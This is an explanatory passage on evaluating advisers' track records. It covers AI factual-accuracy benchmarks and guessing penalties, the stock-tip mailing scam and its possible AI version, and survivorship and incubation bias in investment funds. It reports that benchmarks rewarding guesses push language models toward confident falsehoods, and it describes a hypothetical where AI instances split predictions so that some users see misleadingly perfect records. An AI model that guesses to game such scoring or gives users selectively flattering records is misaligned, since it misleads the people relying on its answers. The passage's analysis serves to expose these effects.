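| Claude 3 Haiku | 24.7% | 5.1% | 20.6% | 8.2 |

(The paper prints 38.0% for GPT-4o's correct given attempted, but its other figures give 38.6%.)

GPT-4o scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on overall correct but lower on correct given attempted. The second result doesn't show that Claude was better at recognising what it knew, because the two models attempted different shares of the questions. If GPT-4o had declined enough questions to attempt only 65%, it would have matched Claude on correct given attempted as long as no more than 27% of the answers it dropped were right. Since 39% of all its answers were right, a modest ability to pick out its weaker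 ones would have been enough. Determining which model had more self-knowledge would require each model's full curve of accuracy against the share of questions attempted.

The F-score also encourages guessing. Wei and colleagues show that a model always gains by answering when it has a better than even chance of being right, however much a mistake would harm the user. The actual threshold is even lower. With c correct answers, i incorrect ones and n refusals, the F-score is 2c ÷ (2c + 2i + n). Replacing a refusal with a guess that has probability q of being right adds 2q to the expected numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises the score whenever q is more than half the current F-score. The threshold is therefore lower for models with lower scores. GPT-4o could gain from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right, and Claude 3 Haiku from any guess above about 4%.

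### Penalties for wrong answers

Most AI tests encourage guessing even more strongly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is a main reason why language models still state falsehoods with confidence. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess can only help. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that says "I don't know" when unsure, so developers who train models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave partial credit at most. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

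Their remedy is to deduct points for mistakes and to state the deduction in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points, an adviser with probability q of being right expects

q − k(1 − q)

from answering. This is above zero when q > k ÷ (1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the tester sets k ÷ (1 + k) equal to t, which gives

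k = t ÷ (1 − t)

The penalty k is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75 and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The client who earned £1,000 from a right answer and lost £3,000 from a wrong one should therefore want an adviser that answers only when it is more than 75% sure. This is Chow's rule again, because compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and a mistake loses 1 + k, so declining loses 1 − t times as many points as a mistake.

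Exam boards have penalized wrong answers for decades, including on earlier versions of the American SAT and on India's engineering entrance exam. Kalai and colleagues think AI tests should announce the scoring rule, as exam boards do. If the confidence threshold for answering is hidden, a cautious model will suit some users and a bold one others, so no model will be best for everyone unless it is always right. A single model can adjust to a stated threshold and be the best at every level. A tester can also ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model's errors fall as they should when the threshold rises. The results approximate a risk-coverage curve based on the model's own decisions about when to answer.

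Heavier penalties can change how models rank. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the SimpleQA results above would give GPT-4o −144 points per 100 questions, o1-preview −102 and Claude 3 Haiku −54. Haiku would rank first despite answering only 5% of the questions correctly, and a model that never answered would score 0, higher than all three.

Heavy penalties also require a reliable answer key. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions had problems such as ambiguous wording or more than one correct answer. A perfect adviser marked wrong on those 3% would still score 97% under ordinary marking, but only 70 points out of 100 with a penalty of 9 for each wrong answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later released *SimpleQA Verified*, a set of 1,000 questions from the original test, after removing duplicates and dealing with incorrect labels and an uneven spread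 of topics.

### A current test that penalises mistakes

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Models are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, so a model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. A model that answers everything and gets half right scores 0.

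At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy, with 39% of its answers right. But when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 81% of the time rather than declining, so its score was about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus got only 36% right but had the highest score, 4.8, because it declined more often.

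Scores have since risen a lot. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page. In October the company released a new version of the benchmark without the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Gemini 4 Carbon leads the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

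These scores depend heavily on the choice of penalty. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, at 68%, so its score of 46 means it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's published figures imply that it got roughly 59% right and 5% wrong. With no penalty, Fable would lead. Carbon moves ahead once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point, and with a penalty of 9 it would score around 18 while Fable would score about −130. Fable might decline more questions if it were told the penalty was that large, which is why Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the penalty. But on the behaviour measured so far, someone checking drug doses should prefer Carbon, while someone who only needs ideas to check later might prefer Fable.

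### Models that decline nearly everything

An adviser that never answers scores 0, which can be a good result under any scoring rule that penalizes mistakes. Jackson and colleagues acknowledged that such a model would have ranked fourth of the 36 models at launch. They considered this case rare because every model had attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one had attempted at least 65%.

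Six months later, one model came close. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model from the Chinese open-source AI group OpenBMB, declines the vast majority of the questions. It scored −1, while other models of about its size scored between −70 and −89, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). In September it had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' results page, at 1%, and the next lowest was 12%. The hallucination rate is the number of questions a model answered wrongly as a share of all those it didn't get right. Together, the 1% rate and the score of −1 imply that MiniCPM5-1B got at most about 1% of the questions right.

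A user on the model-sharing site Hugging Face saw the 1% figure, asked why such a small model was beating the leading ones, and called it almost the ideal engine for retrieving knowledge. The user had mistaken the figure for a measure of knowledge. OpenBMB replied that a small model can score well by often refusing to answer, and that readers should consider the figure together with the answer rate and accuracy. The group had left the result out of its own list of achievements for that reason. The model still deserves its lead over similar models that guess, because a tool that declines to answer when unsure does less harm.

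A model can also decline often without being good at choosing which questions to decline. OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, attempts 29% of the questions and gets 8% of the total right, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so more than two-thirds of the answers it gives are wrong. It still scores −12, far above the −53 for Qwen3.5 9B, a larger model that gets twice as many questions right but makes many more mistakes.

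Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and avoiding hallucinations separately in its overall ranking of AI models. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the ranking and avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%. A model that never answered would get all of the 5% and none of the 10%, the same total as one that answered everything and got half right. But readers can still tell the two models apart because the figures are kept separate.

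### Whether models know their own limits

Penalties only help if a model can tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that models are bound to make some errors after their initial training, because many facts follow no pattern. They expect a model at that stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong if a fifth of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. But they think a model can avoid false answers by saying that it doesn't know.

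Wei and colleagues tested this in two ways. When they asked models to state their confidence in each answer, higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models were consistently overconfident. They also asked a model the same question 100 times and counted how often it gave its most common answer. This worked better. For o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being right. A model's behaviour may therefore contain more information about its uncertainty than its stated confidence does. The rise in AA-Omniscience scores suggests that newer models are much better at acting on that information, at least when recalling facts. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, has a hallucination rate of only 4%.

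Forecasting may require a harder kind of self-knowledge, because a client often already has a market price or a crowd forecast and needs to know when the AI's forecast is better. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) studied this in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, using forecasts from four openly available models on 4,974 resolved yes/no questions. The models could not search for information and did not see the outside forecast, which came from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. Even the best of the four did much worse overall than the outside forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.095 against 0.076. But each model sometimes came closer to the outcome than the outside forecast did, and the researchers checked whether its stated confidence was higher then.

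They measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen win has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen loss. A useless rating gets 0.5.

| Signal | AUC for predicting when a model beats the outside forecast |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.463–0.501 |
| Stated confidence, adjusted using past results | 0.533–0.572 |
| The model's own estimate of its chance of beating the outside forecast | 0.594 |
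| Past relative performance | 0.681 |

An AI's stated confidence was no better than a coin toss at predicting whether it would beat the outside forecast. Showing the AI that forecast and asking directly whether it would win helped a little. The best predictor was a statistical model that learned from earlier resolved questions when each AI tended to win, using the source of the question and other information available at the time. Some of its advantage came from having past results to learn from, but stated confidence still did much worse even with those results.

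Tiwari and colleagues also used a version of the risk-coverage curve to examine where adding the AI forecasts improved the outside forecast. Ranking the questions by adjusted stated confidence achieved 11% of the possible improvement from a random order to a perfect one. Ranking by the models' direct self-assessments achieved 31%, and ranking by past relative performance achieved 65%.

This is consistent with the SimpleQA results, because a model can be confident and nearly right but still lose to a market. For example, a model that gives 97% to an event that happens loses to a market that gave it 99%. The study also used fairly weak models, which made their forecasts after the events, though their training data ended before each question's forecast date. Today's best systems, with access to search, may judge themselves better. Until someone shows that they do, a client deciding when to overrule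 a market should give more weight to an AI's past results against that market than to how sure it sounds.

To learn when to trust an adviser, a tester also needs its answers to the questions it would have declined. Without them, nobody can tell whether it was right to decline or too cautious. The tester can get them by asking for a best guess and a confidence level on every question, as Wei and colleagues did, and applying a confidence threshold afterwards. This produces a curve showing how accuracy changes with the share of questions answered, and each client can choose a point on it. But the threshold has to be fixed before anyone sees the results. An adviser that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and attaches random confidence levels will still get its three most confident answers right one time in eight, and could then claim to be 100% accurate when confident.

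### Silence before and after the outcome

Suppose an AI adviser is asked 100 yes/no questions, answers 30, and gets all 30 right. How strongly this suggests skill depends on what happened to the other 70. If the adviser declined them before anyone knew the outcomes, and the record shows each refusal, the record is very strong evidence of skill unless the questions were easy. A guesser would have about a one in a billion chance of getting 30 right, whichever 30 it chose. Based on the same record, the client can expect an answer only 30% of the time.

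If the adviser declined the same 70 questions but nobody logged the refusals, its 30 answers are just as good as before. But without the coverage figure, the client can't work out how often the adviser will be useful. The client also can't tell this record from one the adviser edited later.

An adviser that withdraws its mistakes after the event needs no skill to produce a perfect record. If it guesses at all 100 questions, it has a more than 99.99% chance of getting at least 30 right, and it can delete the other answers. A knowledgeable adviser can also produce a perfect record almost every time, so a client can't tell from the record whether the adviser is knowledgeable or guessing.

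An adviser can also withdraw a forecast after making it but before the outcome is known. Suppose it gives a bill an 80% chance of passing, then withdraws the forecast the day before the vote, when party leaders admit they don't have the votes. By then, the bill is almost certain to fail. An accurate log would keep the original 80% with its date and add the withdrawal as a later entry.

Even a slight suspicion that an unlogged record was edited later makes it weaker evidence, as with the ten correct answers earlier. If the client thinks there is a 1% chance that the adviser removed its mistakes, the record can multiply the odds that the adviser is skilled by at most about 100, however many right answers it contains.

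## The stock-tip mailing scam

An adviser can also show someone a perfect record without deleting anything that person has seen, by telling different people different things. In the stock-tip mailing scam, a sender writes to 1,024 strangers, telling half of them that a share will rise in the coming week and the other half that it will fall. At the end of the week, the sender drops the 512 people who got the wrong tip and repeats the process with the other 512, using another share. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct tips in a row, and the sender asks that person to pay for the eleventh.

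| Week | Letters sent | People left with only correct tips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 512 |
| 2 | 512 | 256 |
| 3 | 256 | 128 |
| 5 | 64 | 32 |
| 8 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 |

The sender needs neither knowledge nor luck. He sends 2,046 letters over the ten weeks, and exactly half of them, 1,023, are right, so anyone who saw them all would know that his predictions are no better than coin flips.

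If each event has m possible outcomes and the sender wants k correct predictions in a row, he needs mᵏ addressees to be sure that one of them sees only correct predictions. Each extra round multiplies the list by m, so twenty rounds of rise-or-fall tips would take just over a million people. In an example from the mathematician John Allen Paulos's book *Innumeracy*, the sender starts with 32,000 people and stops after six rounds, when 500 of them have seen only correct tips. If all 500 pay $500 for a seventh, he collects $250,000. He has posted 63,000 letters by then, so he makes a profit if each costs less than about $4. If only one in ten of the 500 pays, each letter has to cost less than 40 cents.

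### From a magazine story to a television stunt

The scheme appeared in fiction long before Paulos described it. In *Letters from a clairvoyant*, the Dutch science journalist Hans van Maanen traced it to a short story by Antony Ferry in the Canadian magazine Maclean's of 15 April 1954. *Alfred Hitchcock Presents* adapted the story for television as "Mail Order Prophet" in October 1957. An accountant, Ronald Grimes, gets letters from a "J. Cristiani", who correctly predicts an election, a boxing match and more. After five correct predictions, Grimes has won $700. He then takes $15,000 from the company safe and invests it in a Canadian mine on Cristiani's advice.

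The shares go up and Grimes, now rich, resigns, telling a doubtful colleague that he is too sceptical. The colleague goes looking for Cristiani and learns from a postal inspector that he is in prison for fraud. Cristiani had taken money from the last 125 people on his list and sent them all one more prediction, which he had made up. Grimes had been lucky, and the tip he paid for was no better evidence of Cristiani's powers than the free ones.

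Nobody seems to know where the idea came from. Ferry's widow remembered only that he had talked about it at the newspaper where he worked. Paulos told van Maanen that it came up in a chat with friends, one of whom had wasted money on a stock newsletter. Paulos had earlier said on Twitter that he remembered a minimal version from an early book by the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

Another mathematician, Jordan Ellenberg, calls the story the parable of the Baltimore stockbroker. He has often heard people tell it as true, but he writes in *Betting On Math*, an extract from his book *How Not to Be Wrong*, that he could find no evidence that it ever happened. The closest thing he found was a 2008 British television programme, *The System*, in which the illusionist Derren Brown sent a woman called Khadisha the winners of five horse races in a row. Brown had started with 7,776 people (6⁵), enough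 to leave one person after five races with six horses each. Before each race, he divided the remaining people into six groups and gave each group a different horse, then carried on with the group whose horse won. Khadisha was the one person left after the fifth race, and Brown encouraged her to bet as much as she could on a sixth. Unlike a real fraudster, the programme offered refunds to the people who had bet and lost.

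Brown also filmed himself tossing ten heads in a row. He kept tossing a coin for more than nine hours until he got them. A run of ten heads takes 2,046 tosses on average, the same as the number of letters in the ten-week scheme.

### Evidence of real cases

Betting tipsters have carried out at least one round of the scheme. Sports Illustrated's *1-900-RIPOFFS* (1991) reported that Lombardi Sports Wire, a tipping service in New York state, sent different letters to two groups of customers before a college football game between Pitt and Notre Dame. One letter urged customers to back Pitt to win in a blowout, and the other said the same of Notre Dame. Tipsters call this "double-siding" and do it to keep some customers happy so that they come back. But a single split gives half the customers only one correct tip, far short of ten in a row.

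A second case is a disputed accusation. John Brodie, a former star quarterback, had agreed to predict results on television for the Price Group, a tipping firm. He later sued the firm, and said he had learned that it told some bettors to back one team and others to back its opponent. The firm's head, Marc Meghrouni, replied "Never, ever", according to the Los Angeles Times article *For Better or Worse* (1997). Both men had an interest in being believed, and the newspaper had no letters like Lombardi's to compare.

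Two of the paper's reporters bought tips from the Price Group for $2,000 each. The first got 13 tips for one Saturday, and ten were right. The next day the firm asked for another $5,300 for its professional football picks. A week later the second reporter got tips that would have lost him $7,000. These results could have happened without the firm giving different customers opposite picks. Someone guessing at 13 games gets at least ten right about 4.6% of the time, so a firm with many customers will have some who start with a day like that.

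One customer's experience can't show whether a firm gave different callers different tips. Sports Illustrated's *SCORECARD* (1987) describes a reporter who got a free tip that the New York Jets would beat the Seattle Seahawks. The tip was right, and that same week the firm rang him to sell three more "sure winners". He would have got that call whether the firm had told every caller to back the Jets or had told some to back the Seahawks.

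There is little evidence that anyone has run the full scheme, in which a sender repeatedly drops the recipients who got wrong tips. escabeche (2012) asked on a forum, in *Is this famous investment scam real or fiction?*, whether anyone had ever done it, and nobody could name a case. One user said that most football tipsters work this way, but gave no example. A successful sender might well escape notice, because someone who gets one wrong tip from a stranger has little to report. Many of the tipsters' customers were also betting illegally and didn't want attention.

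Another reason to think the scam is rare is that there are easier and much cheaper ways to cheat, such as writing to everyone and claiming that last week's tip was right. A commenter in the same thread, "michaelh", calculated what it would take to earn $100,000 a year by selling to people who had seen eight correct weekly tips. At $2,000 a sale, the sender needs 50 buyers. If one in ten of the people who have seen eight correct tips buys, he needs 500 of them, and must therefore start with 128,000 interested people every year and drop nearly all of them.

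Sports Illustrated caught one tipster's salesmen misrepresenting his record. Stu Feiner let the magazine monitor his picks for four weeks, and got 19 right and 32 wrong. After a 7–7 weekend, one of his salesmen told an anonymous caller from the magazine that they had "swept the board". A brochure advertised a documented record of 9–3 for the season, but Feiner explained that this was his first week, before the magazine started counting. Other tipsters claim inside information they don't have. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Long Island Resident Pleads Guilty* describes how Cory Zeidman's organisation did this, using fake names and high-pressure selling, and how its victims lost millions of dollars.

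### Running the scheme by e-mail

E-mail removes the cost of postage. In *PREDICTIONS ABOUT THE PREDICTION SCAM*, a short article for the computer-security magazine Virus Bulletin, Pun, Parsons and colleagues (2008) asked why spammers had not taken up the scheme. They thought the main obstacle was time. A sender needs to reach the same people repeatedly while real events play out, and each mass mailing gives spam filters another chance to block him.

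Their solution was to put all the predictions in one message. A sender could pick ten matches for the coming weekend and e-mail each recipient one of the 1,024 possible sets of results. By Monday, one in every 1,024 recipients would have a perfect set. Filters have only one mass mailing to catch, because afterwards the sender can write to the few winners by hand or wait for them to contact him. He might give each set of predictions its own login to a website and admit only people whose set was right. There he could sell them the next prediction, or forecasting software that infects their computers. Victims who want to hear from him may turn off the filters that would protect them.

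Pun and colleagues were speculating, and did not try the scheme or estimate its costs. A million e-mails would produce about 977 perfect sets, but if only one recipient in a hundred reads the message and remembers it on Monday, that leaves about ten people. The single message is also easier to expose than the letters in the original scheme, where people who get a wrong tip never hear from the sender again. Here everyone has all ten predictions in writing, and two recipients who compare them will disagree about five matches on average.

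They expected the scheme to work if someone did try it, because the recipients would have checked the proof for themselves. *Would you Pay for Transparently Useless Advice?* (Powdthavee and Riyanto, 2015) gives some support to this. It found that people would pay for predictions of purely random events after seeing a short run of correct ones. According to New Statesman, the participants bet on five flips of a fair coin, so they knew that nobody could have any skill at predicting the results, whereas it is at least plausible that somebody could predict a share price. Those who did well on a statistics test were as likely to pay as those who did badly.

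### What the person with ten correct tips should believe

Suppose Anna is the one who gets ten correct tips. If the sender was splitting his list, she had a 1 in 1,024 chance of being in the right half every time. If he was honestly guessing and sent everybody the same tips, the chance that all ten would be right was also 1 in 1,024. Her evidence for skill is therefore equally strong against either kind of unskilled sender. An adviser who is right 90% of the time would get all ten right 35% of the time, so Anna's result is 357 times as likely from that adviser as from an unskilled sender. The ratio is the same for ten correct answers to questions fixed beforehand.

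The 26% chance that Anna's sender is skilled is not too high, because although somebody was bound to get ten correct tips, that person was not bound to be Anna. Counting the recipients confirms the figure. Imagine 1,000 senders who each write to 1,024 people. One is skilled and sends everybody the same tips, and the other 999 split their lists. Each splitter produces one person with ten correct tips, for a total of 999. The skilled sender produces either 1,024 such people or none, with an average of 357. On average, 357 of every 1,356 people with perfect records have a skilled sender, or 26%. Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 999 by 357 gives the same answer. If the 999 were honest guessers instead, they would also produce 999 perfect records on average, though each guesser would nearly always produce none and very occasionally 1,024 at once.

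Ellenberg says that the victim's mistake is not knowing how many chances the broker had. For Anna, the number of chances matters less directly, by changing the probability that a letter came from a skilled sender. If the skilled sender writes to only ten clients, while each splitter still writes to 1,024 people, the skilled sender produces an average of only 3.5 perfect records and the splitters produce 999. The probability that Anna's sender is skilled falls from 26% to 0.35%, and the eleventh tip is then barely better than a coin toss. Frauds write to far more strangers than good advisers do, so anyone who gets an unexpected letter should start by assuming that the sender is very unlikely to be skilled.

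There are other reasons to start with a low estimate of the chance that a tipster is skilled. Michael Roxborough, whose firm set the odds for most legal American sports betting, asked the Los Angeles Times why anybody who could really pick winners would give them away instead of betting on them. An adviser who is right 90% of the time may not exist. Sports Illustrated reported that honest tipsters who let others monitor them were lucky to beat 52.38%, the rate at which a bettor breaks even after the bookmaker's commission, and a bookmaker told the Los Angeles Times that the best aim for 55%. Someone with a 55% success rate gets ten out of ten only 2.6 times as often as a guesser does, so ten correct tips are weak evidence of the skill a tipster might have. They are strong evidence only of a much higher level of skill, which the tipster almost certainly lacks.

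Even real skill at that level would be worth little to her. A bettor who risks $110 to win $100 and is right 55% of the time makes an average of $5.50 per bet, so she would need 364 bets to earn back a $2,000 fee.

### What someone else should believe when shown the same letters

Now suppose the sender shows Anna's ten letters to Ben, who was never on the list. If the sender was splitting the list, someone was certain to get ten correct tips, and he could have shown Ben that person's letters, whoever it was. The probability that Ben would see a perfect record is therefore 1 if the sender was splitting, compared with 1 in 1,024 that Anna would receive one.

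How much Ben learns depends on how common it is for senders to split their lists. The table assumes that one sender in a hundred is right 90% of the time and sends everybody the same tips, and that the rest guess, and some of them split their lists.

| Share of unskilled senders who split | Likelihood ratio for Ben | Ben's probability of skill | Anna's probability of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 357 | 78% | 78% |
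| 1% | 32 | 24% | 78% |
| 10% | 3.5 | 3.4% | 78% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.7% | 78% |
| 100% | 0.35 | 0.35% | 78% |

If one unskilled sender in ten splits, Ben learns almost nothing. If they all do, the perfect record should make him slightly more doubtful than he was, because splitters always have one to show and skilled advisers have one only 35% of the time. Anna's 78% stays the same throughout because splitters and honest guessers were equally unlikely to give her ten correct tips. (Her figure assumes that all senders write to equally many people, so in practice it should be much lower.)

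Anna and Ben can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same ten letters, because the sender chose Anna before he knew the results and chose what to show Ben afterwards. Viewers of *The System* were in Ben's position, because the programme was going to feature whoever got five winners. Khadisha's own chance of getting them was 1 in 7,776.

Ben's evidence would be as strong as Anna's if he had learned of the letters in a way that didn't depend on the tips being right. A colleague who has read Anna's letters since the first week has evidence as strong as hers, because he would have seen any wrong tips too. A friend who hears about the letters only because Anna is excited by the tenth is in a position closer to Ben's, since people whose second tip was wrong don't call their friends about it. Those people do have a clue about whether the sender is honest, because an honest adviser might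 well write again after a mistake, and a splitter never does.

### An AI adviser in many private conversations

An AI system could give its users records like Anna's. In a hypothetical case, a million people ask an AI adviser the same ten yes/no questions over several months, such as whether a certain share will be higher by Friday. Each person talks to a separate instance and sees only their own conversation. If half the instances say yes and half say no to each question, with a new split each time, about 977 people will see ten correct answers and about 9,800 others will see nine.

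The obstacles that Pun and colleagues described mostly disappear with AI advisers. Users start the conversations themselves, so no filter blocks the adviser, and it can wait months for the results. Nobody needs to remove the people who get bad answers, because they tend to stop asking. A user who counts from the first question has evidence like Anna's, while someone who reads online about that user's ten correct answers is in Ben's position.

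A company could divide its users deliberately, but the same thing can happen by accident. Language models usually generate words partly at random, so separate instances can answer the same question differently, and they are most likely to do so on questions the system has no information about. The table shows what happens when 1,024 users ask ten such questions.

| How the instances answer | Average number of users with ten correct answers | Chance that no user has ten |
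|---|---|---|
| Deliberate even split each time | 1 | 0% |
| Each instance guesses separately | 1 | 37% |
| All instances give the same guess | 1 | 99.9% |

Deliberately splitting predictions among users guarantees that someone gets a perfect record, while guessing separately for each user only makes this likely. With a million users the difference is negligible, because separate guessing will almost certainly give between 880 and 1,070 of them ten correct answers. Ben should therefore discount a user's perfect record just as heavily when the cause may be innocent. A system that honestly told everyone "50%" would leave nobody with an impressive record.

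Users can expose both kinds of variation by comparing answers. If the instances divide evenly on a question, the chance that ten randomly chosen users all got the same answer is 1 in 512. The users have to ask the same thing at about the same time, since news can justify a change in a forecast. Advice about what to do may also differ for good reasons, because people differ in how much they can afford to lose, but whether a share will rise by Friday doesn't depend on who is asking.

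Comparing notes only with other satisfied users would make things worse. The 977 lucky users all received the same ten correct answers, so they would agree completely and might take this as confirmation. They would need to include people who gave up on the adviser, or compare answers to a question that is still open, such as the eleventh, on which they would be as divided as everyone else.

Asking the same question several times in new conversations can help identify the cause of a disagreement between answers, because random variation will often give one person both answers, whereas a company that split its users by account would probably give each person the same answer every time. But a company could hide a deliberate split by assigning answers at random, and then only its internal records would show what it had done. Either way, about half of the pooled answers would be wrong.

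If all users received the same answers, including on open questions, then nobody is dividing them into groups that get different predictions. But the same ten predictions sent to a million users are still only ten predictions, and the adviser may have got them right by guessing.

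## Investment funds that close, and funds tested in private

Track records can also mislead without anyone lying or picking out the best one to show. Investment companies close funds that do badly or merge them into other funds, and some databases then list only the funds that remain. The average return rises even though no fund has done better. This is survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by the members that remain after the failures drop out.

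Suppose the managers of 800 funds have no skill. Each year, each fund has an even chance of beating the market by 10 percentage points or trailing it by 10, and companies close any fund that trails two years in a row. After three years, the expected results are:

| Results | Funds | Average per year while open | Open after year 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead in all three years | 100 | +10 | Yes |
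| Ahead in two years, behind in one | 300 | +3.3 | Yes |
| Behind, ahead, behind | 100 | −3.3 | Yes |
| Ahead, behind, behind | 100 | −3.3 | No |
| Behind, behind | 200 | −10 | No |

The 500 open funds beat the market by an average of 3.3 points a year. The correct average is zero, which an analyst gets by also counting the closed funds for as long as they ran and giving every year of every fund equal weight.

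The closed funds matter even to a client who has the full record of the one open fund they are judging. Because that record is partly luck, a sensible forecast starts from the average fund and moves only part of the way towards this fund's own results. If the fund beat the market by 10 points a year and the client moves a quarter of the way, the forecast is +2.5 points from a starting point of zero, but +5 from a survivors' average of about +3.3. *Picking Through the Alpha Graveyard* (2018) warns investors against judging only by the complete records of survivors.

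### How large the bias is

*Mutual Fund Survivorship* (Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues, 2002) used returns from 1962 to 1995 for 2,071 American mutual funds, which pool the public's money to buy shares. By the end, 725 of the funds had disappeared, and these had returned about 4 percentage points a year less than the survivors. For every period of a given length within those 34 years, the researchers compared the average return of the funds that survived to the end of the period with the average for all funds.

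| Length of the sample | Survivorship bias per year (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.07 |
| 5 years | 0.37 |
| 10 years | 0.66 |
| 15 years | 0.85 |
| 20 years | 0.94 |
| 34 years | 1.06 |

Overstating returns by one percentage point a year would overstate an investor's final wealth by roughly 40% over 34 years. These figures are probably a little low, because the researchers found no returns for 53 of the funds that disappeared.

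The bias grows with the length of the sample because companies look at several years of results before they close a fund. If they look at three, a fund's return in 1980 counts towards the decisions made in 1980, 1981 and 1982, so a bad 1980 could lead to the fund's closure in any of those years. A bad return in the final year of the sample has counted towards only one decision. Longer samples contain a larger share of older years, whose returns have counted towards more decisions. In the example with 800 funds, the bias is zero after one year, because no fund has closed yet. It is 3.3 points after two or three years and 3.75 after four, and it levels off near 4.5. Carhart and colleagues show that the bias would be the same for samples of every length if companies closed funds based on a single year's results.

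This helps to reconcile earlier estimates. Brown and Goetzmann (1995) used 12 years of returns and estimated the bias at 0.2 to 0.8 points a year. Elton, Gruber and Blake (1995), in *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, followed the funds that existed at the end of 1976 until 1993. When a fund merged, they used the terms of the merger to calculate what its investors had received. Their estimates of 0.71 to 0.91 points are close to what Carhart and colleagues found for samples of 15 to 20 years. Malkiel (1995), who used quarterly returns from 1971 to 1991, also concluded that the bias was larger than previous researchers had thought.

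### Luck that seems to last

Clients care more about whether last year's best funds will do well again than about how the average fund does. Survivorship bias can make it look as if the best funds repeat their success, even if nobody has any skill. Brown and colleagues (1992) explained in *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* that this can happen when some funds take bigger risks than others.

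Suppose 100 cautious funds end each year 2 points above or below the market, and 100 bold funds end it 20 points above or below, all by chance. Any fund that trails by more than 10 points in a year closes. After two years, all the cautious funds remain, along with about 25 bold ones that beat the market by 20 points both years. An analyst who sees only these survivors will find that the best funds in the first year were also the best in the second. But about 50 bold funds beat the market in the first year, and in the second they only matched it on average. Brown and colleagues gave numerical examples in which this effect was strong enough to explain the evidence then available that past performance predicts future performance.

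The 800 funds in the earlier example show the opposite pattern. Companies closed a fund only after two bad years in a row, so every survivor that trailed the market in the first year must have beaten it in the second. Only two-thirds of the survivors that beat the market in the first year did so again. An analyst who looked only at the survivors would conclude that bad funds tend to recover.

Both effects are at work in real funds, because funds differ in how much risk they take and companies look at several years of results. Carhart and colleagues found that good and bad performance persisted less among survivors than in their full sample. Survivorship therefore can't explain the persistence in their data, and it hid some of it.

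Carhart and colleagues also applied a test from *J Shape of Performance Persistence* (Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser, 1997). If persistence is only a product of survivorship, the worst earlier performers should also do surprisingly well later, because a fund that is still open after terrible results probably takes large risks. The data did not show this pattern. But persistent returns are weak evidence of skill, because most of the persistence disappeared once Carhart and colleagues allowed for the kinds of shares each fund held, including whether those shares had recently been rising.

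### Incubated funds

Some companies test new funds in private before selling them, a practice known as incubation. A company starts several funds with a small amount of its own or its employees' money. After a year or more, it opens some of them to the public and closes the rest. Each fund it opens already has a real history of returns, and American rules have allowed the company to advertise that history without mentioning the funds it closed.

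If the companies in the first example had run all their funds privately for the three years, then opened only those that beat the market in at least two of those years, they would have opened 400. They would have advertised an average advantage of 5 points a year, but the funds' expected advantage from then on would have been zero.

Evans (2010), in *Mutual Fund Incubation*, found much the same thing in real funds. While they were private, incubated funds beat other funds by 3.5%, after adjusting for risk. When they opened to the public, they attracted more money than other funds, but then their performance advantage disappeared. According to Darden School of Business' *Watch Out for Fairy Tale Returns*, companies had incubated almost a quarter of the new funds in his sample, which ran from 1996 to 2005. One company had started about a dozen funds, and one of them returned 30%. Investors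 put more than $2 billion into that fund, but its results as a public fund were mediocre.

The closed funds were hard to find because most had never appeared in commercial databases. *Does Alpha Really Matter?* (Evans, 2009), a companion paper, traced them through the reports that even private funds had to file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator. The funds that companies opened to the public had beaten the ones they closed by more than 13 percentage points a year, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for risk. Companies seem to have chosen funds for their raw returns, which a fund can raise by taking more risk while the market is rising.

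This makes it doubtful that selection accounts for the whole 3.5%. Incubated funds have other advantages that end when they open. While the funds are private, clients aren't constantly adding and withdrawing money, and *Star Creation* argues that some companies subsidise the funds. A client could therefore see the results of every fund a company had tested and still expect too much, because the tests took place under easier conditions.

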